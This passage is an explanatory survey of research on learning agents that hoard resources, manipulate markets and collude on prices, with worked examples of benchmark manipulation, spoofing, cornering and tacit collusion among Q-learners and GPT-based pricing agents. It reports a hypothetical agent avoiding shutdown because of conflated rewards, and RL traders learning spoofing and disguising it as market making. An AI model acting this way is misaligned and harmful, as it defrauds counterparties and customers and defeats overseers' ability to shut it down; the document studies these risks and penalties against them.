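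Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation β, however slight, leads to the worst policy if M is large enough and ε small enough. The longer version of the paper, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), shows that ε below β/3 and M above 9/β² are sufficient. For a β of 0.01, steel must arrive less than once in 300 tries and a sale must be worth more than 90,000 times the storage cost. The example with M = 20 shows that these bounds are cautious. But slight conflation is dangerous only if the agent can rarely reach its real goal. With ε fixed at 1/15, the same arithmetic gives a threshold for β of about 0.07, even for an enormous M.

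Reward learning can produce much more than slight conflation. Suppose people always compare two single-step clips that start in the same state, and the comparisons link all the states together. The reward for the starting state cancels out, so the choice depends only on the value of the states where the clips end. The algorithm treats this value as reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, it learns the value function plus a constant, so β = 1. In the steel example, the agent then hoards whenever M is above about 1.08, which covers nearly every case where selling paperclips is worth the storage cost.

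That proof covers only clips of a single step. In longer clips, more of what people see is actual reward, so the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues say that longer clips also lead to severe misalignment, but that should depend on how much of the mixture is value. They also concede that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real systems, whose learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact blend of the two.

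Some evidence comes from an older Atari experiment, in which Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to play *Montezuma's Revenge* using a reward learned from people. The agent has to climb a ladder to get a key that it needs to finish the level, but it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. A video shows the learned reward rising as the agent climbs, which is what conflation would produce. The game also has the two features that make the steel example go wrong: the agent can stand on the ladder for any length of time, and it can finish the level only once.

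Conflating means with ends could give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown even when people want it to shut down. Marklund and colleagues imagine feedback that favours steps towards shutting down. An agent that earns reward for each step may stay on so that it can keep taking them. Unlike the chess robot in Omohundro's argument, this agent has no further goal that staying on would serve.

People can make the same mistake when they write a reward by hand. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle closer to its destination, and it learned to circle the destination without arriving. Rewarding progress instead of position can avoid this. Knox and colleagues (2024) considered a reward called the advantage, which compares an action with the best one available in the same state. In the steel example, using the steel has an advantage of 0 and keeping it has an advantage of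 about −2.12 per step, so the agent no longer gains by hoarding. An exact advantage function preserves the best policy, but Knox and colleagues found that agents trained on learned approximations of it did poorly.

### Making the resource useless

An agent that gathers a resource without using it may still want it only as a means. The optimal agent in the growth model, for example, builds for 40 years before it makes its first paperclip. A better test of whether a resource has become an end is to make the resource useless and see whether the agent still pursues it.

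Suppose the paperclip machine in the steel example breaks permanently. An agent with the correct reward stops accepting steel, because storage costs 1 per step and no sale can follow. An agent whose learned reward has a β of 0.15 keeps holding steel, because it still collects 1.66 per step. The mazes with surplus keys are a partial version of this test, since some of the keys remain useful.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran a fuller version with GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI. The model had to reach a goal square on a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model picked up the key in all 100 runs. With the door removed, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its moves off the best route were towards the key. Most, but not all, of its pursuit of the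 key therefore depended on the key being useful.

The remaining 17% is hard to attribute to training. The prompt explained what keys and doors were, which may have suggested that the key mattered. The model also moved optimally about 97% of the time. In another test, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67.3% of runs, but an agent with no preference for keys could do the same, since collecting the key didn't lengthen the route. Interpreting this result requires knowing how often the model took that route when no key was there.

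In a convincing test, collecting the useless resource must therefore leave the agent worse off. The agent must also be able to tell that the resource is useless and will stay useless, because keeping spare keys is sensible if more chests might appear. And the experimenter has to change the setting after training. The agents in the apple-gathering game fought less when apples were plentiful, but they had trained under those conditions, so the comparison can't show whether a habit learned under scarcity would persist.

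If the agent still pursues the resource, we can find out why by checking its score on the training reward. Langosco and colleagues note that an agent scores poorly if its goal has misgeneralized, but scores well while still doing the wrong thing if the reward was badly specified.

| Observation | Ordinary means | Habit in the policy | Error in the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The resource becomes useless and costs effort to get | The agent stops | The agent continues | The agent continues |
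| Score on the reward used in training | High | Low | High |
| More training after the change, with the same reward | Little change | The pursuit should fade | The pursuit should persist or grow |

The last row is a prediction, though Abdel Sadek and colleagues' results support it for habits, because their agents stopped prioritizing keys once enough training mazes had surplus keys. Similar training would not help the steel hoarder, because it has learned a reward for holding steel whether or not the machine works. More training would only make it better at hoarding until someone corrected the reward.

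## How a profit-seeking agent manipulates a market price

An agent that hoards steel makes steel more expensive for itself and for everyone else who needs it. The amount by which an agent's own trading moves the market price is its price impact. Someone who buys one kilogram can take the price as given, but an agent that buys a large share of the steel on sale can't, because its purchases today affect the price it faces tomorrow.

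For most traders, price impact is only a cost. If each unit bought raises the price by L, someone who buys x units pays on average Lx/2 more per unit than the starting price. In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) examined whether traders trained by deep reinforcement learning allow for this cost. In their simulations, the trained traders behaved broadly like a rational trader that knows exactly how the market works, though not always to the same degree.

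Market manipulation is trading or signalling meant to profit by moving a price away from where it would otherwise be. An agent that can predict how its purchases raise a price can also raise it on purpose, and it has a reason to do so if it owns something else whose value depends on that price.

### A thousand contracts

A benchmark is a published figure, such as the average price of a day's trades, that other contracts refer to. In a made-up example, an agent holds Q contracts that each pay the benchmark price of steel, and each unit of steel it buys raises that price by L. If it buys x units, it gains LxQ on the contracts. It also pays an average of Lx/2 too much for each unit of steel, so if it later sells the steel at the original value, it loses Lx²/2. Its net gain is

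LxQ − Lx²/2.

Each additional unit of steel adds LQ to the value of the contracts but loses Lx on resale. The agent therefore keeps buying until x equals Q, for a net gain of LQ²/2. If L is 0.01 and Q is 1,000, the agent buys 1,000 units and raises the price by 10. It makes 10,000 on the contracts and loses 5,000 on the steel, which leaves it with 5,000. The contracts' counterparties lose 10,000, half of which goes to the people who sold the agent overpriced steel.

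The agent has no use for the steel and deliberately loses money on it. The best amount to buy depends only on the number of contracts, because L affects the gain and the loss equally. A benchmark is therefore tempting to manipulate when the contracts that depend on it are worth much more than the trades that determine it, which is common in real markets.

If the agent also pays a fee of 1 for each unit of steel, it buys 900 units and nets 4,050. With the same fee, an agent that holds 100 contracts or fewer buys nothing, because buying would not be profitable.

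Other traders can reduce the agent's gain if they anticipate the manipulation. They know the steel is worth no more than before, so they can sell to the agent as soon as the price starts to rise. If this reduces L to 0.001, the agent's net gain falls to 500. The people who sell it the contracts might also expect the manipulation and charge 10 more for each one. The agent then pays an extra 10,000 for the contracts, but once it has them, it still does better by buying the steel. It ends up 5,000 worse off than if it could have credibly promised not to manipulate the price.

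Surveillance deters the agent only if the fine is large enough to make up for the cases that regulators miss. If they catch one manipulation in ten and the agent keeps its profit, a fine of 5,000 reduces its expected gain only from 5,000 to 4,500. The fine has to exceed 50,000 to make manipulation unprofitable. In practice, US and UK regulators fined six banks more than $5 billion for manipulating foreign exchange rates, according to *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, 2019).

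### A benchmark in a simulated market

Shearer and colleagues put a benchmark manipulator into a simulated market for one security. Traders submit limit orders, each with the worst price they will accept, and an order book lists the unmatched orders. Ten background traders buy and sell for their own reasons, unrelated to the benchmark. To set a price, they estimate what the security is worth and add a random profit margin.

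The manipulator trades in the same way but also holds 40 units of the benchmark, or minus 40 if it gains from a fall. It can shift its order prices in the direction it wants by 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000, on a security worth about 100,000. The benchmark is the volume-weighted average price of all trades. Shearer and colleagues chose this formula because Duffie and Dworczak had found it fairly robust in *Robust Benchmark Design* (2014).

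They then looked for equilibria, in which no trader would do better by switching to another of the available strategies. In every market setting, they found an equilibrium in which the manipulator shifted its prices by 2,500. The manipulator stopped short of the largest shift, much as the agent in the steel example stops buying at 1,000 units. It lost money on its trades but gained more than that on the benchmark.

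The background traders gained too, because the manipulator gave them better prices, so they had no reason to avoid it or help anyone stop it. But the total gains from trade fell, since the manipulator's prices led some traders to take positions that would not otherwise have suited them. Under natural assumptions, the losses fall on outsiders who hold the opposite side of the benchmark. They don't trade in the model, so they can't respond.

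In the 2019 version, the manipulator followed a hand-written strategy. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) added strategies produced by deep reinforcement learning and reported the same pattern of gains and losses. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites the published version of this work as a case of an agent trained to maximise profit learning to manipulate a benchmark.

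### Profiting from trades alone

The benchmark manipulator makes its money outside the market. It is harder to see how an agent could profit just by buying and then selling. If each unit bought raises the price by 0.01 and each unit sold lowers it by 0.01, an agent that buys 1,000 units and then sells them makes no profit, even before fees.

In *Stock-Price Manipulation*, Allen and Gale (1992) showed that traders can still manipulate a share price just by buying and selling, without insider trading or releasing false information, both of which were already illegal. In their model, a trader who knows nothing special about a company can profit this way, provided that investors think the trader might know something.

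Allen and Gorton (1991), in *Stock Price Manipulation, Market Microstructure and Asymmetric Information*, gave a reason why purchases might move prices more than sales. People who buy for ordinary reasons can usually choose when to trade, and they do best when they trade together. At other times, a purchase is more likely than a sale to come from someone with inside knowledge, so the price reacts more to it. Suppose purchases raise the price by 0.01 per unit and sales lower it by only 0.005. An agent that buys and then sells 1,000 units makes 2,500. The price also ends 5 higher than it began, although nothing about the company has changed, so the strategy can't work for long if other traders learn from it.

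A price can also respond unequally to buying and selling because impact often grows more slowly than the size of the trade. If impact follows the square root of size, buying four units at once moves the price twice as far as buying one, while buying them one at a time moves it four times as far. An agent can therefore buy one unit at a time and sell all at once, pushing the price up more than it pushes it down.

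In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) tested whether a trained agent would find a way to profit by manipulating the price. In their market, a trade of size v permanently moves the price by θ|v|^δ, up for a purchase and down for a sale, where δ is 0.1. The agent also gets a worse price on a trade if it trades faster. It has 21 steps and must start and finish with no holdings.

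Tsaknaki and colleagues derive a formula for the best plan for buying at one constant rate and then selling at another. With their parameters, the plan is to buy about 0.18 units in each of the first 18 steps and sell about 1.1 units in each of the last three. The purchases raise the price about five times as much as the sales lower it.

An agent trained by trial and error, without being told any of this, was compared with a method that knew the correct form of the market model but had to estimate its parameters from the same amount of data. When prices were moderately volatile, the agent found profitable manipulation even with little data and did better than the other method. When prices were very calm, the other method did better because its estimates were almost exact. When prices were very volatile, neither method worked, because the noise hid the effect of the agent's own trades. Volatility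 therefore protects a market from manipulation to some extent, but it also harms everyone who trades there.

### Cycles that last for months

*Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (Zhou, Chen and Wei, 2026) simulates a market with 20,000 small traders who tend to buy after the price has risen. One large agent, controlled by a small neural network, trades against them and tries to have the highest return after 2,000 trading days. An evolutionary algorithm adjusts the network by keeping the variations that earn more.

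The trained agent repeated a cycle of about 222 days. It bought for about 26 days, pushed the price up for 38, sold for 130 and then waited for the price to settle. Over 20 simulated runs it earned 37.7% on average, or roughly 4% a year. While pushing the price up, it used wash trading, in which a trader buys and sells at the same time to create activity. The designers had allowed wash trading and built the model so that it raises the price. But when Zhou and colleagues removed that effect without retraining the agent, its average return rose slightly, from 36.7% to 39.7%, so its profits did not depend on the effect.

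Using simplified equations, they found that the cycles could persist without any herding by small traders, but disappeared when impact was proportional to trade size. That fits Tsaknaki and colleagues' finding that profit comes from the curvature of the impact. The cycles also lasted only if the agent's capital was above a threshold, although agents just below it still made money. The word "necessary" in the title is too strong for markets in general, since the benchmark manipulator in the steel example profits with proportional impact. The small traders also never learn, whereas people who had lived through eight or nine such cycles would probably start selling before the agent did.

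### Orders that are meant to fail

A trader can also move a price without buying anything. In spoofing, a trader places large orders that it intends to cancel, so that others see heavy demand or supply and change their own prices. The United States banned spoofing in 2010, but the ban is hard to enforce because honest traders also cancel orders, so regulators have to work out what a trader intended.

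Wang and Wellman (2017), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, built a market much like the one Shearer and colleagues later used, with 28 or 65 background traders. Some traders ignored the order book and relied on their own estimates of value, while others used recent orders to predict which prices would be accepted. The spoofer placed an order for 200 units just below the best offer to buy. That side of the book held an average of only 12 ordinary orders in the smaller market and 30 in the larger one. Whenever the best offer changed, the spoofer instantly replaced its order so that nobody could trade with it.

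Prices rose after the spoofer arrived, and they rose more in the smaller market. To measure how much the spoofer could earn from this, Wang and Wellman had it buy when it found a price below the long-run average value, wait 1,000 steps with or without spoofing, and then sell when it found a buyer offering more than that value.

| Background traders | Average profit without spoofing | Average profit with spoofing |
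|---|---|---|
| 28 | 201.8 | 206.1 |
| 65 | 46.3 | 50.5 |

Spoofing added about 2% to the profit in the smaller market and 9% in the larger one. The rest came from honest trading, because prices tended to return to their average even without spoofing. Even a modest expected fine would make spoofing a bad choice here. A spoofer that wasn't perfectly fast might also sometimes have its fake buy orders filled before it could cancel them.

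The harm to others was clearer. Traders who used the order book lost money to the deception, while those who ignored it gained, but by less than the others lost. When Wang and Wellman let the background traders choose their strategies again, fewer of them used the order book. In most settings some still did because the information was useful, so the market remained open to spoofing, though less than before.

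Wang and Wellman wrote the spoofing strategy by hand, but *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes later experiments in which a reinforcement learning trader, trained only to maximise profit, discovered spoofing when it could place and cancel limit orders. It also describes a model that learned to disguise spoofing as market making, the legitimate practice of offering to buy and sell at the same time. However, in 2020 work by Wang and Wellman, summarised in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, spoofing that evaded better and better detectors also became less effective at moving prices.

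### False information and language-model traders

Lies about a company can move its share price without any unusual trading. Allen and Gale note in their working paper *Stock Price Manipulation* that US law has prohibited releasing false information about firms since 1934. Language models make this method easy, because they can produce any number of plausible messages. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) studies a reinforcement learning trader that can use a language model to write social media posts in a simulated market. Such a trader can buy shares, write favourable posts about them and sell when other traders respond.

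In that study, a separate learning algorithm decides what the language model should do. There is much less evidence on whether language models that make the trades themselves would manipulate prices. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, placed such models in a type of experimental market known for producing bubbles among human traders. The models did not reliably produce large bubbles, and their strategies varied less than people's. A manipulator that relies on excited followers might therefore have fewer of them in a market of language models, but no trader in these experiments was trying to mislead the others.

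*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) reports an experiment in which language-model traders are told to maximise their total profit. The market price depends on the sum of all orders, so each trader's order moves the price against it. The experiment studies collusion, in which competitors protect their profits by all limiting their orders, so it doesn't show whether one model would mislead the others.

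### Cornering the steel

None of these manipulators aims to keep what it buys. A corner, by contrast, combines price manipulation with resource acquisition, because the agent gains control of so much of a resource that people who need it have to buy from the agent.

In another made-up example, a market has 100 units of steel at a price of 10. Other firms need 40 units to keep their factories running and would pay up to 30 for each. An agent quietly buys 80 units for 800, leaving the other firms 20 short. It sells them 20 units at 30 each, for 600, and has 60 left. If nobody wants the remaining steel, the agent loses 200. If it can make paperclips from that steel, which it would otherwise have bought at 10 a unit, it gains 400. Cornering a market is therefore less risky for an agent that can use the resource, as a paperclip maker always can with steel, than for a speculator who has to resell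 it.

The agent may also gain from a high steel price without selling any steel. Suppose it needs one unit of steel for each box of paperclips while its only rival needs two. The rival's costs limit what the agent can charge, and customers want 1,000 boxes whatever the price. If the price of steel rises by 1, the agent's costs rise by 1 per box but it can charge 2 more per box, so it gains 1,000 in total. Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs.

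The agent is now in the same position as the holder of 1,000 benchmark contracts. If each extra unit of steel it buys raises the price by 0.01, and it can later resell the extra steel at the original value, its best plan is to buy 1,000 extra units. The price of steel rises by 10 and the agent is 5,000 better off, although it has no financial contracts. Customers pay 20,000 more for their paperclips. An agent that already supplies its rivals with steel could raise their costs by charging them more, without buying any steel itself.

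This only works if the higher price hurts the rival more than the agent. If both needed one unit per box, the agent's margin would stay the same and the extra purchases would be a pure loss. It also fails if customers stop buying, if the rival finds a substitute, or if mines elsewhere produce more steel in response to the high price. This added supply is likely to defeat a long corner in anything other people can produce.

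### What the designers supplied

The simulations differ in how much the agent had to discover. Wang and Wellman's spoofer had nothing to discover, and Shearer and colleagues' first manipulator only chose from a list of five price shifts. According to Tsaknaki and colleagues, early reinforcement learning work by Martínez-Miranda and colleagues, including *Learning Unfair Trading* (2015), also left the agent little to discover, since the designers defined the manipulative actions in advance and the agent learned when to use them. Tsaknaki and colleagues' agent could only buy and sell, and had to work out the size and timing of its trades itself.

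But that agent had to end with no holdings, and the price had no trend to exploit, so it could not make money honestly. Like the starving agents with no food on the grid, it had no good alternative. Wang and Wellman's market is a better place to test temptation, because a trader there can already earn most of the available profit honestly. If a learning agent in that market took up spoofing for an extra 2%, that would be stronger evidence of its readiness to manipulate than a large profit from manipulation in a market with no honest way to earn one.

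Profit was also the stated objective in all these experiments, so the agents were only pursuing the goal they were given, like a player who conquers the map in *Civilization IV*. Researchers could run a stronger test by giving the agent another task, such as keeping a factory supplied with steel within a budget, and checking whether it moved prices to help with that. They could also make the steel useless, as in the tests with keys, by taking away the agent's benchmark contracts. Q would then be zero, and so would the best amount to buy.

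## How pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high

The market manipulators made money by moving a price themselves. Sellers can also make money by all keeping their prices high, a kind of collusion that needs no explicit agreement. Each seller gives up customers it could win today by cutting its price, so a pricing game can show whether an agent that pursues only its own profit will learn not to undercut a rival.

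### What undercutting earns

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied a simulated market with two firms whose similar products each cost 1 to make. The firms set their prices at the same time in every period. Customers choose between them according to a logit formula, which divides sales smoothly instead of giving them all to the cheaper firm. If firm 1 charges p₁ and firm 2 charges p₂, firm 1 sells

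q₁ = 100 × e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

units. The 2 is the quality of the products, the 4 reflects how readily customers switch when prices differ, and the 1 stands for the option of buying from neither firm. The factor of 100 only sets the scale.

| | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive level | 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
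| Monopoly level | 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| Firm 1 undercuts | 1.66 | 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.1 |

At the competitive level, neither firm could earn more in that period by changing its own price. The monopoly level is what a single owner of both firms would choose.

If firm 1 undercuts the monopoly price, it gains about 7.4 in that period. If firm 2 responds by charging the competitive price forever, and firm 1 then does the same, firm 1 earns about 11.5 less in every later period than it would have at the monopoly price. Undercutting therefore lowers firm 1's total discounted profit if its discount factor γ is above about 0.39. If firm 2 charges the competitive price for only one period, γ has to be above about 0.65. If firm 2 never responds, undercutting is always profitable. High prices can last only if firms expect retaliation, just as a stronger agent can be kept peaceful by neighbours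 who refuse to trade after an attack. The firms must also not know which period is the last, because nobody can retaliate after it.

To compare experiments, economists put profits on a common scale:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Δ is 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the monopoly level. A firm that earns 28 in this market has a Δ of (28 − 22.3)/(33.8 − 22.3), or about 0.5.

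A high Δ may mean that firms' algorithms haven't learned that undercutting is profitable, rather than that they are holding back for strategic reasons. In 2008, Waltman and Kaymak found that simple learning algorithms restricted output, which raises prices, and restricted it even more when they had no memory and considered only profit from the current period. Such algorithms can't punish rivals, so Calvano and colleagues suspected that they had failed to learn the best strategy.

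### Algorithms that retaliate

Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. Each algorithm keeps a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of the total discounted profit from charging price a in state s. The state consists of the two prices from the previous period, which is all the algorithm remembers. With 15 possible prices, the table has 225 states and 3,375 entries. After each period, the algorithm updates the one entry it has just used:

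new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + γ × best Q in the next state)

The learning rate α sets the weight of the latest experience. For example, suppose the old estimate is 300, the profit is 30, and the best estimate in the next state is 310. If α is 0.15 and γ is 0.9, the new estimate is 301.35.

The algorithms start by choosing prices at random and do so less often over time. Otherwise, they charge the price with the highest estimate. They can't communicate, and nobody instructs them to collude.

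Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of the learning rate and how quickly random choices fade. In the middle of this range, a pair of algorithms took 850,000 periods on average to settle on stable strategies. The average Δ was between 0.7 and 0.9 across the whole range.

To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers took pairs of algorithms whose behavior had settled and forced one to make the price cut that would earn it the most in a single period, then let it choose its own prices again. The other algorithm cut its price in the next period, and the two then gradually raised their prices, in most cases returning to the old level within five to seven periods. This retaliation made the forced cut unprofitable more than 95% of the time. After a small forced cut, both algorithms lowered their prices further before raising them, which is hard to explain if they were just drifting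 back to their old prices.

The algorithms also showed little restraint when it could no longer increase their profits. Algorithms with no memory can't tell that a rival has cheated, and their profits were only slightly higher than the coarse list of prices alone would produce. With γ at 0.35, too low for even permanent retaliation to protect the monopoly price, Δ fell to 0.16, just above the roughly 0.12 that would result from rounding the competitive price up to the nearest one on the list. These results are good evidence that the algorithms had learned to avoid undercutting each other as a means to profit. They had no reward for high prices as such or for the rival's welfare.

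Collusion weakened with more firms but didn't vanish. Δ fell from 0.85 with two firms to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. It also fell below 0.6 when a firm entered and left the market at random.

### How much depends on the learning method

A firm that changed its price every minute would need about 590 days to complete 850,000 periods, and it would charge many bad prices along the way. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before the algorithms settle, and that firms could train them in simulation first. They tested the simulation idea by giving trained algorithms new partners. Δ dropped from 0.85 to about 0.2, so most of the coordination had been specific to the original pairs, but the new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the original time. This makes the delay less of an obstacle, although the simulated market was identical to the "real" one, which a firm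 could not count on.

The economists Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that the outcome can change substantially when an algorithm knows that customers buy less as prices rise. An ordinary Q-learner learns only about the price it has just charged, but an algorithm with this knowledge can also learn something about prices it didn't try. *Algorithmic Collusion*, a reply by Calvano and colleagues, attributes the disagreement to how the algorithms explore, and argues that those that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies. The reply defends the original result but concedes that the algorithm's design matters. Firms rarely disclose which pricing software they use, so nobody can tell from these simulations how common collusion is in real markets.

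### Caution learned from bad luck

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a financial market and finds both real retaliation and a learning error with similar results. The Q-learning traders in the simulation know what an asset is worth. If they trade heavily on that knowledge, they push the price towards the true value and leave less profit for one another, so they do better as a group by trading cautiously. They can see the previous price but not one another's trades. The market also contains traders who buy and sell at random, and investors who ignore news about the asset's value.

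When there is little random trading and many investors ignore the news, a large price move is a fairly reliable sign that someone traded aggressively. The algorithms learn to trade cautiously after moderate price moves and aggressively after large ones. An aggressive trade is therefore likely to start a period of competition that lowers everyone's profits, including the aggressive trader's.

When random trading is heavy, prices reveal too little for this to work, yet the algorithms often still trade cautiously. A made-up example shows why. Suppose a cautious trade always earns 6, while an aggressive one earns 30 or loses 10 with equal probability, for an average of 10. An algorithm with a learning rate of 1/2 considers only immediate profit and starts with the correct estimate of 10 for the aggressive trade. If its first aggressive trade loses 10, the estimate falls to 0. The algorithm then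 switches to the cautious trade and, unless it experiments, never corrects the estimate. If the first trade instead earns 30, the estimate rises to 20, and the algorithm keeps trading aggressively until losses eventually push the estimate below 6. Underestimates therefore tend to last longer than overestimates, because the algorithm stops making the trades that would correct them.

Dou and colleagues call collusion through retaliation "artificial intelligence" and collusion through the learning error "artificial stupidity". In their simulations, greater patience increased the first but made little difference to the second. More random trading weakened the first and strengthened the second. Comparing results at different levels of patience and random trading therefore helps to tell the two apart when profits alone are not enough to do so.

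Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues say at the outset that their traders have no agreement or intent. The objection is reasonable, and Dou and colleagues acknowledge that the learning error may not count as collusion in Calvano and colleagues' sense. But both routes made prices less accurate and the market less liquid, so other investors lose.

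The difference matters more for predicting what a better algorithm would do. A trader that holds back to avoid retaliation has found a means to its goal, and a more capable learner would probably find it too. But if the trader holds back because of a few unlucky losses, a more capable learner should discover that trading harder earns more.

### Language models that worry about price wars

Language models don't need hundreds of thousands of practice periods. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents based on GPT-4 set prices in Calvano and colleagues' market for 300 periods. Each agent was shown both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, and could write notes to read in later periods. The instructions told each agent to maximise the user's long-run profit, but did not suggest colluding or retaliating,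 or mention that the rival was also a computer program.

Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both told the agent to explore different strategies. The first also warned it not to take actions that "undermine profitability". The second allowed risky experiments and pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and almost reached monopoly profits. The second gave an average profit of 28.6, or a Δ of about 0.55. When asked, agents given the first version also said that lower prices sell more, so the wording seems to have changed which considerations the agents acted on rather than what they knew.

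When Fish and colleagues gave the two firms different versions, the agent with the second version charged less and earned more. A firm that cares only about its own profit therefore has some reason to prefer the second, more competitive wording, at least against a rival using the first. Both firms still earned more than the competitive profit.

The agents' notes suggest that they kept prices high to avoid price wars. Of 88,419 sentences, only 239 mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs, erased the agent's notes and inserted a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised prices by 0.039 on average, while inserting a sentence about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. For comparison, the monopoly markup was about 0.92. Erasing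 the notes may also have affected prices, but it can't explain why the two sentences moved them in opposite directions.

Evidence of retaliation is weaker. For each 1-unit fall in its rival's price in the previous period, an agent lowered its own price by about 0.10 with the first version of the instructions and about 0.02 with the second. Suppose firm 1 cuts its price from 1.92 to 1.66 for one period and gains 7.4. At the stronger rate, firm 2 would lower its price by about 0.03 and then gradually raise it again, which would cost firm 1 only about 2.6 in total. Retaliation that mild would not deter a firm that could calculate its effects, so the agents may be avoiding a price war that their rival would not start. However, they may react more strongly to a large cut than to ordinary price changes. A forced price cut like the one in the Q-learning experiment would show whether they do.

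Telling the agents to prefer earlier profit to later profit hardly changed the average price, which was 1.685 with the instruction and 1.689 without it. This doesn't show that the agents ignored the future, because a mild preference for early profit should not make them undercut if they expect lasting retaliation.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the first version of the instructions. The average profit was 27.19 (a Δ of about 0.43), which was well above the competitive level but further from the monopoly level than GPT-4's average. GPT-4 had said it would not help with collusion when Fish and colleagues asked it directly, so a merchant might not expect these results. Their agents could communicate only through prices. In other experiments, language models running simulated vending businesses could message one another, and some used the messages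 to form cartels.

### Low bids and divided markets

Bidders can collude by keeping prices low. Fish and colleagues also had two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item worth v to each. The higher bidder won and paid its own bid. In a single auction, competition pushes both bids up to v and leaves no profit. If both bid almost nothing and each won half the time, each would earn about v/2 per auction.

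Agents told that lower bids mean lower payments earned 0.115v on average (a Δ of about 0.23), while agents told that higher bids win more often earned 0.006v. This small change in wording removed nearly all of the extra profit.

Firms can also divide a market between them. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which two language models, acting as firms, each choose how much of two goods to produce. One firm can make the first good for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs are the reverse. Each good sells for 100 minus half the total quantity produced of that good. The firms soon specialised, each often making about 80 units of its cheaper good and 5 of the other.

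It is efficient for each firm to specialise in the good it makes more cheaply, even though this can look like an agreement to divide the market. Without collusion, each firm would make about 47 units of its cheaper good and 27 of the other, and both goods would sell for about 63.3. If each firm instead makes 80 and 5, the price falls to 57.5 and each earns slightly less, so Δ is about −0.02. Such a division isn't evidence of high prices, though it may still be harmful if the firms later cut production.

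### Rules that make collusion unprofitable

A regulator who examined one of these agents alone would find it doing what its owner asked. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper with the same short title, likewise attributes collusion in general to agents successfully pursuing goals that leave out the wider effects. Both papers therefore propose changing what collusion earns, in addition to training or instructing each agent to behave well.

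Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested this in the two-good market with three small commercial models, which played against copies of themselves and one another. In one condition, the agents were free to maximise profit. In another, their prompts also contained a ban on collusion and market division. In the third, a monitoring program looked for signs of market division and could issue a warning, then fines, then a suspension. Firms that changed their behaviour could return to good standing.

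| | No rules | Monitoring and penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 5.6% |

Each condition had 90 runs, so severe cases fell from 45 to 5, a large drop. The written ban brought no reliable improvement. However, the collusion score measures how far firms specialise and how much one firm dominates each good, compared with the outcome without collusion. The division into 80 and 5 units would count as severe even though it lowers prices. The result therefore shows that penalties can break up a divided market, but not that customers pay less. The agents under monitoring also received a notice every round about their status and how to improve it, so the fines may not explain the whole drop.

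As with fines for market manipulation, a penalty has to make up for the cases the monitor misses. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compare the expected penalty with the extra profit from colluding in one round. In Calvano and colleagues' market, monopoly pricing earns a firm about 11.5 more per period than competition. If the monitor catches one case in ten, the penalty has to be at least 115. But if the monitor needs ten periods to gather its evidence, the firm has earned about 115 extra by then, and the penalty has to be ten times as high.

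A penalty based on market outcomes doesn't require proof of intent, so it could also correct the learning error in Dou and colleagues' simulations, since an algorithm that keeps losing money on cautious trades should try aggressive ones again. But it can also punish firms whose prices are high for legitimate reasons, such as rising costs. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could instead obtain a suspected firm's algorithm and test it in a simulation of its market. There, they could force a price cut and see whether the algorithm retaliates, which they can't do with a human manager.

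## Language models running simulated businesses

The firms in those experiments could only set a price, place a bid or choose how much to produce. An agent that runs a whole business also has to find suppliers, bargain with them, restock and answer complaints, which gives it many ways to make money, both honest and dishonest. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI systems, has put most of the leading language models in charge of a simulated vending machine and published accounts of how they behaved and what they earned.

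### One machine, one year, $500

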